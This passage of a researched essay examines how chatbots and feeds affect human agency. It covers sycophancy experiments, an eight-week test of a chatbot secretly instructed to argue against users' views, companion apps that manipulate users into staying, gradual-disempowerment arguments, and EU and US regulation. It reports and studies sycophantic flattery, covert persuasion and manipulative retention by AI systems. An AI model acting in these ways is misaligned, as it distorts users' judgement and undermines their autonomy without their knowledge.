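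The classification is another source of error. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Small error rates also matter more when the thing being counted is rare. The model flagged about 76 in every 100,000 conversations as having severe potential for false beliefs. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of those 76 would be false alarms. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

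Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two worked with them on the company's data. Anthropic has an interest in low rates. The outside authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had earlier co-written a paper arguing that gradual disempowerment threatens humanity, so any bias may not all favour low rates. The team has published its prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

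Anthropic (2026) has since given outside researchers more independence by letting three teams design their own analyses of about 250,000 Claude conversations each, from April and May 2026. Claude still classified the conversations, and the teams saw only aggregated results. A Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. But in nearly three-quarters, people set the direction and Claude assisted, and they usually adapted what it produced.

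### Why the rise and the ratings are hard to read

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations can't fully explain the increase. Signs of actual harm also increased, then fell at the end of the period.

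The rise may have come from changes in what people chose to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations and 40 of them, or 4%, have this potential. A better model then makes fewer basic mistakes, and 300 complaints disappear. The same 40 conversations are now 5.7% of the remaining 700. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling a chatbot about their troubles. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations from a real increase.

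Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but this is partly circular because regret was one of the signs. A company that relied on ratings might learn that a scripted message had backfired, but it would miss users who were satisfied with the conversation and had come away with false beliefs.

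The researchers also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score replies in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the scoring model pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as the average reply, so training on those scores would do little to worsen or fix the problem.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

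Transcripts can't show how the same person would have judged a quarrel after talking to a less agreeable chatbot. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, whose final version appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

The 11 models in the study included OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Companies have since replaced most of them. The main finding, that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher, which would put it at about 87%. The models also endorsed 47% of actions involving harms such as deception or forged signatures, and sided with 51% of people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong.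 The researchers picked those Reddit posts because of the verdict, so the human rate there was zero by design. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. Reddit's top answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention "commendable" and blamed the park.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of sycophancy. In two, people imagined being in a conflict and read either a reply that took their side or one that told them they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after the sycophantic version, on scales from 1 to 7.

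| What people rated | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Their own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were at most about half as large when the conflict was real, presumably because people already had firm views about it. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. People's judgements didn't change when the reply had a warm tone or when they were told it came from a human, although they trusted a supposed human more.

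The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They compared a chatbot that approves with one that disapproves, so they can't show whether an approving chatbot makes people more stubborn than having no chatbot at all. Some of the difference between the two groups may have come from criticism making people humbler. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check whether participants acted on them.

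Participants were assigned to chatbots at random, so on average the two groups had equally good cases in their own conflicts. They still ended up a full point apart on who was right, because of an instruction they hadn't seen. Some participants may have been in the right, and greater confidence would have made them more accurate, but the merits of their cases can't explain the gap between the groups.

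### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear. More sinisterly, a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to move users towards views they don't hold. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

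Researchers built a chatbot service with web search and a phone app, and paid people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they gave a random group a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot did this in passing whenever it could do so naturally, at most once per conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

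The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the hidden persuasion may have had no effect on that measure.

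One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to discuss basic income. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen because so few people were bringing it up. When the subject did arise, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

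The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people answered the final questions immediately after the open conversation, while a hidden remark might have been weeks old. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly either favourable or balanced. The favourable one shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded that much, it would still be far larger than the effect of the hidden remarks.

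These results count against the strongest version of the erosion claim, in which a company gradually remakes its users' opinions without their noticing. If small doses accumulated, the effect should have grown over time, but weekly surveys showed no sign of this. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot more openings to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The effect looked larger among people who had talked about a relevant subject within the past day (0.10) than within the past week (0.06), which would fit an influence that wears off. However, the researchers did that analysis afterwards, and people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

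Some users also noticed the change. On average, those with the altered chatbot found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, either of which would make the change easier to detect.

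The experiment tested one fairly obscure policy for two months, with people who knew they were in a study. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. They also tested a chatbot that opposed people's views, so we can learn little from the results about one that strengthens views people already hold.

Most importantly, openings may not be scarce in personal matters. The woman raises the subject of her sister herself, perhaps every night, and wants a long conversation about it. The side experiment on social media is closer to her situation because people talked at length about the subject on which the chatbot was slanted. That experiment had about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign.

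AI systems can also influence people without making an argument. According to *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, including in how they judge emotions. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) suggests that if companies made chatbots more soothing, people might feel less strongly about some grievances than others. That is a hypothesis, and testing it would require a different experiment.

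### Writing with an AI

An assistant that completes people's sentences can influence them while they are looking for words on a subject they have already chosen. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

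Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, also found that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions, in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't realise this was happening. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The surveys came straight after the writing, so they don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

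*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for why people absorb opinions from suggestions they are free to ignore. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer can approve every sentence and still end up with a more one-sided essay, because she never considered objections she might otherwise have thought of. She would still pass Frankfurt's test of autonomy, since she stands behind everything she wrote.

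### When is it reasonable to defer?

A patient who wants to live and takes the drugs an oncologist recommends is acting on her own values, even if she can't explain how the drugs work. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't harmful in itself. They object to it when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person wouldn't endorse.

Much depends on whether the chatbot is better informed than the person asking. It probably knows more than the woman does about tenancy law or drug interactions. But all it knows about her sister is what she told it an hour after a quarrel. If she asks for a verdict, she may get her own account back and mistake it for an outside opinion. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who considered their source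 objective.

She also needs a way to notice when the advice is bad. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to give either accurate or faulty advice. People did better with accurate advice than with no assistant, and worse with faulty advice. Consulting the assistant made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers.

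Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students doing mathematics, contrasts this with using a calculator, where the student hands over the arithmetic but still decides how to solve the problem. By that standard, someone who has decided to apologise and asks a chatbot to help with the wording isn't surrendering anything. Asking the chatbot whether to apologise, and doing whatever it recommends, comes closer to surrender.

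Questions of value are harder, because it isn't clear what would make anyone an expert on what she should care about. Sharma and colleagues think that people must discover their values for themselves, and they rate the systematic outsourcing of moral judgement as severe. Yet people have always taken moral guidance from priests, elders and friends, and someone who has thought carefully about whom to follow may be as autonomous as someone who follows nobody. A chatbot is a riskier guide, because its maker can change it overnight and its verdict may depend on how she tells the story. She could instead ask it for the best case her sister could make. She would still be relying on it heavily, but she would have to decide for herself whether the case was any good.

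## Could small effects on individuals add up to a loss for a whole society?

If one woman lets a chatbot judge her quarrels with her sister, the two of them are the people most affected. If millions of people do the same, the total harm could simply be the sum of the harm to each of them. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. Harm to that many people would be a serious public health problem, but everyone else could carry on as before.

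A whole society loses something only if the changes in some people also affect those who haven't changed. Someone who deletes every app could still have a newspaper that writes its headlines to suit a feed, friends who arrange their evenings on one, and neighbours who vote based on what they saw there.

### A slow build-up to a sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, much as greenhouse gases do, until society is too fragile to survive a shock. The second argument has four steps:

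| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems cause many small disruptions in different parts of society | Some. Experiments on feeds and chatbots have found small effects on habits, opinions and judgement |
| 2. The disruptions spread and make one another worse | Power grids and financial markets can fail like this, but it is untested for feeds and companions |
| 3. Society gradually loses its ability to recover | None yet |
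| 4. A shock that society would once have survived causes permanent collapse | None yet |

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, weak digital security, surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have all weakened society by the time an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow and regional conflicts grow into wars. Manipulation by recommender systems and AI assistants is only one of those five causes. This definition would not cover a society that never collapsed but whose members slowly stopped directing their own lives, though people also use "accumulative risk" more loosely for any harm that builds up through small effects.

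One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That example supports the second step better than the fourth, because the world recovered from the pandemic. Another objection is that such a process is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that the world really is complex, and that researchers could watch for critical thresholds. But Kasirzadeh does not specify where those thresholds lie, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the argument.

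### Losing influence over culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that needs no sudden shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't function without people. If AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and people's influence weakens with it. Their argument about culture, by which they mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, comes down to five steps:

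| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, which limited how harmful it could become | A plausible reading of history that is hard to test |
| 2. AI takes over more of the work of making, selecting and sharing culture | Strong for selecting, since feeds already do it, and growing for the rest |
| 3. What spreads is increasingly what suits the software or its targets | Some. Twitter's ranking favoured angry political posts, though users slightly preferred the chronological ones |
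| 4. Culture changes faster than people can learn to protect themselves | None yet |
| 5. People lose their influence over culture, which weakens their influence over the economy and the state | None yet |

The limit in the first step exists because a community that adopts a ruinous idea tends to fail, and the idea fails with it. Software could keep spreading such an idea even if nobody believed it. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early and mostly harmless example of culture passing through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character called "Sydney". Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, falls into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. But the process still depended heavily on people,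 who found Sydney interesting enough to share.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people produce more art than ever but have less say in where culture is going. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make and share ambitious traditional work while remaining marginal within modern states, and they accept that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself". In the extreme outcome, AI systems make culture mostly for one another, and people can no longer understand it.

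The change could begin well before that. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the assistants subtly alter the values expressed in the teams' work, and these teams outcompete people working alone, culture could shift even though a person signed every piece of work. In experiments, biased suggestions from writing assistants changed what people wrote, which supports the first part of this argument.

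*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes the bolder claim that disempowerment begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It says this is already happening, arguing that recommender systems have radicalised politics and shifted elections. The work it cites for support dates from 2014, before experiments on feeds and politics found much smaller and less consistent effects.

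### How an effect could reach other people

A changed habit can affect others if it outlasts its cause. On X, people kept following the activists the algorithm had shown them. Skills may also change. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which, within three months of starting to use AI, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. A patient whose doctor has lost some skill can ask another, but will find nobody better when the software fails if all the doctors in the region have lost it too. Researchers would need to test the clinicians again after a period without AI to find out whether the skill returns.

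Ranking may also change what people post, which the experiments on feeds couldn't measure. Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that creators cater to the quirks of recommender systems, but they don't cite a study. Some creators probably do, since marketing firms study X's published weights, but nobody knows how much this has changed culture.

The direction of the effects matters too. Suppose a platform shifts each of its users by 0.1 standard deviations on some attitude. If it pushes half of them one way and half the other, the average doesn't move. If it pushes everyone the same way, the average moves by 0.1 standard deviations, and on a bell curve the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%. In a country of 55 million adults, that is about 330,000 more people with extreme views, though hardly anyone would have noticed a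 change in themselves.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions could have this kind of effect. If most of them are alike, they might nudge their users towards the same opinions, and each user could pass the influence on to friends. People who spent less time together would also put less pressure on one another to change, so a society's values might stop changing. The argument rests on reasoning rather than data, and it assumes that companions are more alike than the friends they replace, which is uncertain when each one adapts to its user.

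### A product people would pay to be rid of

The best evidence of harm to the group shows a harm that can occur without gradual change in individuals. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them.

Each student made a series of choices between keeping an account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for money. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if they had already accepted a lower sum. Someone who exaggerated how much they needed could therefore miss an offer they would have been glad to take.

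Students first answered as if they alone would quit. They then assumed that the researchers had also offered money to every other participating student at their university. Finally, they considered a deactivation that covered all participating students, including themselves, and could either ask for payment or give up money to make it happen. The researchers said they would carry out one of the two large-scale versions if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

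| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others had been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The first row alone suggests that the apps make their users better off. But it compares using TikTok with being the only one who doesn't. The last question compares it with a campus where nobody does, and this gives a different answer:

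using TikTok while others use it: −$24

not using TikTok while others use it: −$24 − $55 = −$79

Each student who joins avoids the larger loss but makes it a little worse for those who stay out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can catch even people who have perfect self-control and know what they are doing. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that the average amount students would pay for everyone to quit rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram after counting students who didn't use the apps. Among users who wished the app didn't exist but kept using it, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

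To test whether students just dislike technology companies or the sight of friends staring at their phones, the researchers asked other students the same questions about map apps. Those students wanted substantial payment to give up the apps even if everyone else did too, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The amounts are less certain than the pattern. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed, so the sample probably makes the trap look worse than it is. Students' doubts may have biased the results the other way, because they put the chance of a mass deactivation of Instagram at only about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less. A month off together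 is also different from abolition. Although 60% of TikTok users would pay for the month, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

The trap is a loss of agency because students can leave the app but can't have what many of them want, a social life that doesn't run through it. The ranking may not be the cause, since an unranked app that all one's friends used could trap people too. Bursztyn and colleagues also found signs that many people would prefer a world without luxury goods. AI companions have no obvious equivalent, since a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have one. But if those friends spent their evenings with chatbots, there would be fewer people to ring, and a similar study could test whether people mind this.

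### One small weekly effect, four outcomes

Most of the other routes depend on how long effects last. Suppose that a feed or chatbot shifts people by 0.01 standard deviations in the first week, too little for almost any study to detect. The total after that depends on what happens to each week's shift:

| What happens | After 4 weeks | After 1 year | After 5 years | 3 months after stopping at 1 year |
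|---|---|---|---|---|
| It compounds: shifts last, and each is 1% larger than the one before | 0.041 | 0.68 | 12.3 | 0.68 |
| It adds up: shifts last and stay the same size | 0.040 | 0.52 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| It fades: people lose 10% of the total each week | 0.034 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| People adapt: shifts last, but each is 10% smaller than the one before | 0.034 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

No real effect could compound like this for five years, because a shift of 12.3 standard deviations is absurdly large. But even after one year, an effect that compounds produces nearly seven times as much change as one that fades. After four weeks, when many experiments end, the outcomes are so similar that telling the largest from the smallest would take about 400,000 people in each group. The last two rows match exactly until people stop using the product, so researchers could tell them apart only by following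 people afterwards.

When an effect fades, its ceiling is easy to calculate:

largest total = weekly effect ÷ share lost each week

If each week adds an effect of 0.01 and half of the accumulated effect fades every week, the total never passes 0.02. If only 1% fades every week, the total can eventually approach 1.0. Whether small effects add up to a loss for a whole society could depend on how quickly they fade, which few studies measure.

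Tests of single replies can't show whether effects fade or build up, and the studies that follow people over time give mixed answers. In the side experiment on chatbots and social media, the shift in opinion fell from 0.17 to 0.10 over three weeks. If it faded at a constant rate, it shrank by about 16% a week. At that rate, a new shift of 0.01 every week would add up to about 0.06 and then level off. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports effects that lasted up to 21 days, but the chatbots made people less confident in their political beliefs, even though researchers had told some of the chatbots to strengthen them. This counts against the idea that chatbots harden people's opinions, though less confident people might also be easier to persuade. In the British companion trial, the chatbots became less appealing to people over time, but people grew more attached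 to them, so people may get used to some effects of chatbots and not others.

### Haven't people said this before?

Critics once warned that novels would ruin young readers, and later generations said much the same about comics, radio and television. Society survived all of them, and these repeated false alarms are a good reason to demand more than a plausible story about the harm from feeds and AI companions.

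Similar fears about earlier media aren't a reason to dismiss the claim. People who grew up with television can't compare their society with a version that never had it, so feeling fine doesn't show that they lost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier media only carried what people had made, whereas AI can replace the people. That is a real difference, but critics of each earlier medium could also point to something new about it. A more useful difference is that researchers can now run large randomised experiments on the product itself. The results so far support neither panic nor complete reassurance.

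Societies also get used to new technology and push back against it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if nobody would protest, organise or change their mind. Jedlička still doesn't expect a calm future, and thinks that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance but think it may backfire. For example, a state that protected its citizens from harmful AI culture would gain power over what they could say. They also expect culture to change too quickly for people to become cautious, as they eventually did with spam. Both replies could be right, but neither has been tested.

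Another objection is that feeds and chatbots compete with families, schools and one another, so their influences may cancel out. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, the effect didn't grow over time, perhaps partly for this reason. But influences cancel out only if they push in different directions, and companies that all rank by engagement push Sam to stay longer, even if they differ on everything else.

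Sam can always switch the app off, but this objection is stronger for companions than for feeds. The student experiment is a good answer for feeds, because someone who quits while others stay can end up worse off than if they had stayed too. Someone who gives up a companion doesn't usually lose touch with friends.

Small benefits to individuals can also add up across a society. Bengio and colleagues note that AI can make medicine and science easier to understand and can help people discuss divisive subjects constructively. They also cite evidence that specialist chatbots bring small to moderate improvements in managing depression, which could make people more able to act on their own plans. A society might become more competent in these ways while losing agency in others, and there is no agreed method for weighing the gain against the loss.

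Bengio and colleagues consider such society-wide effects highly speculative, but they mention that people whose decision-making had weakened might no longer be able to oversee AI systems in critical sectors. The review's writing group included Kasirzadeh and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so its caution doesn't come from ignoring the argument's supporters.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers start looking for such effects by tracking how much of the most popular content is still human-made, and how common and deep relationships with AI become. Those figures would measure how far AI had spread through a culture, but researchers would still have to ask people whether they had wanted this.

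## Which remedies have been tested, and what do laws now require?

Lawmakers favour only some of the remedies that did best in experiments. The best-tested remedy for someone like Sam is a time limit he sets himself. European regulators focus more on autoplay and endless scrolling, but there seem to be no large published trials of removing either. For AI companions, lawmakers have mostly chosen regular reminders and crisis messages, which also seem to be untested.

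### Changing the feed

Self-set limits cut people's app use by 16% in the 2020 experiment on digital addiction. Platforms' own tools seem to achieve less. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), users can easily dismiss the time-management tools on both apps, including those turned on by default for teenagers, and the tools don't meaningfully reduce use. Someone who can dismiss a limit with one tap late at night has to decide again whether to stop, at the time when they are worst at making that decision.

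Another control lets people switch personalised ranking off. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X were already using its chronological feed, but they were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among everyone else may be lower. Switching looks like a reasonable remedy for lost time, since people given chronological feeds in trials spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, though they also saw more untrustworthy content. On X, switching the algorithm off hardly reversed its political effects, so this control looks like a poor way to undo changes in opinion.

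Platforms could also rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues did this with tweets, the resulting feed was less angry, but no user spent a month with it, so its effect on habits is unknown. The evidence on ranking for long-term value is also incomplete. The published tests at Kuaishou and Pinterest measured engagement, but not whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

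A fourth approach, often called bridging, favours posts that people approve of across political divides. X uses a method of this kind to decide which user-written corrections to display under posts. In simplified form, the software fits this model to people's ratings:

approval = the post's general appeal + (reader's leaning × post's leaning)

It then ranks by general appeal alone. Suppose seven in ten users lean left. A post mocking the right wins approval from 90% of them and 10% of everyone else, while a post about flood defences wins approval from 60% of each group.

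ordinary average: mocking post (0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 10%) = 66%, flood post 60%

general appeal: mocking post 50%, flood post 60%

The flood post now ranks first. But both sides can approve of a false post, and a small minority's complaint may never win broad approval. The large trial closest to this approach is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which alternative rankings slightly narrowed the gap in how people felt about the parties.

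Friction, such as a pause before the next video, has the weakest evidence relative to how often people recommend it. Celebrity bedtime reminders on the Chinese platform, for example, increased late-night use. A reminder that appears as a video in the feed can become another video to watch, though a full-screen pause might work differently.

### Changing the companion

The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots also tested the most direct remedy, which is to make a companion do less to form a bond with its user. Cold chatbots left people less attached and no worse off after a month, though people found them duller. The trial mostly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it provides less evidence about the smaller change a company might make.

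Making a companion more candid can change what people do. In the experiments on sycophancy, people who got critical replies about their own quarrel were more likely to apologise than those who got flattery. But they were less keen to use the chatbot again, so a company that made this change might lose customers.

Companion apps could easily say a plain goodbye when a user signs off, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment people left sooner after that than after a manipulative reply. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who have had a companion for a year, and they are the ones who struggle to leave. Some evidence suggests that advance warning softens the loss for people whose companion is about to disappear.

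Break reminders may come too late to matter. California requires one at least every three hours for users known to be minors, but in the survey of 404 regular companion users, more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Crisis protocols, which direct users who mention suicide to a helpline, are easier to defend without a trial because lives are at stake and the burden is small. Still, researchers could ethically compare two versions of the message to learn which one more people act on.

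### What European law requires

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' wellbeing. Three of the Commission's preliminary findings under the Act in 2026 concern feed design. In February it objected to TikTok's addictive design, including an endless scroll that could push people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook. The Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement.

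The European Commission's November finding concerned "rabbit holes". *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* alleges that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. According to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Amnesty International had found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. This evidence shows what TikTok recommends but doesn't measure how much the videos worsen anyone's mood.

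Companies can reply to preliminary findings, and only a final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the legal basis of the Meta finding as contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move. Dittmer supports the cases but complains that enforcement is slow, because regulators have to prove that a platform broke standards nobody had clearly set.

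Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems whose subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, distort their behaviour, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect, which partly avoids the need to prove intent. Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. A companion that prolongs one conversation by a minute and a half wouldn't meet it, though one that did so every evening for a year conceivably might.

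A proposed law would come closer to addressing Sam's problem. The Commission published its draft Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this draft and another recent one are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. Consumer law traditionally protects decisions such as whether to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the draft would clarify that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. Sam's choice to watch another video would then count, even though he pays nothing. The paper also points out that the draft recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances, and not only from age or disability.

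The draft bans ten deceptive designs, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that kept pleading with a departing user might fall under that ban, if regulators treat its words as part of the interface. For autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions, the draft mainly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises a digital rights group, fears that people will click through confusing settings, as they do with cookie banners, and come to hate the law.

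That fear seems reasonable, since few people change a default and existing tools are easy to dismiss. The draft is also a long way from taking effect. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

### What American courts have decided

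In the United States, most of the change has come through lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. But Platformer reports that judges and juries have begun to accept that neither covers a platform's design.

The main cases have gone against the companies, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who testified that she had become addicted as a child, and awarded $6 million. In New Mexico, a jury found thousands of violations, with a penalty of $375 million. The judge later added $567 million and ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta disagrees with that verdict.

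A limit of ninety hours a month on Meta's apps alone would allow three hours a day. The average person worldwide spends about two and three-quarter hours a day on all social media, so the limit would affect only very heavy users.

In August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar payments and changes, including stricter time limits, age checks and blocks on night-time use (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and as of late August the court had not yet approved the deal (Tech Policy Press, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*).

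An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* welcomes the changes but objects that key features that maximise engagement stay on by default. About 1,200 school districts are also suing over the costs of dealing with students' problems, and the next federal trial, in a case brought by Tucson's schools, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

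Jury verdicts and settlements don't resolve the scientific dispute. A civil jury decides whether a company is probably responsible for harm to one plaintiff, and an app could badly hurt that person while barely affecting the average user. A settlement is even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing.

### Rules for companions

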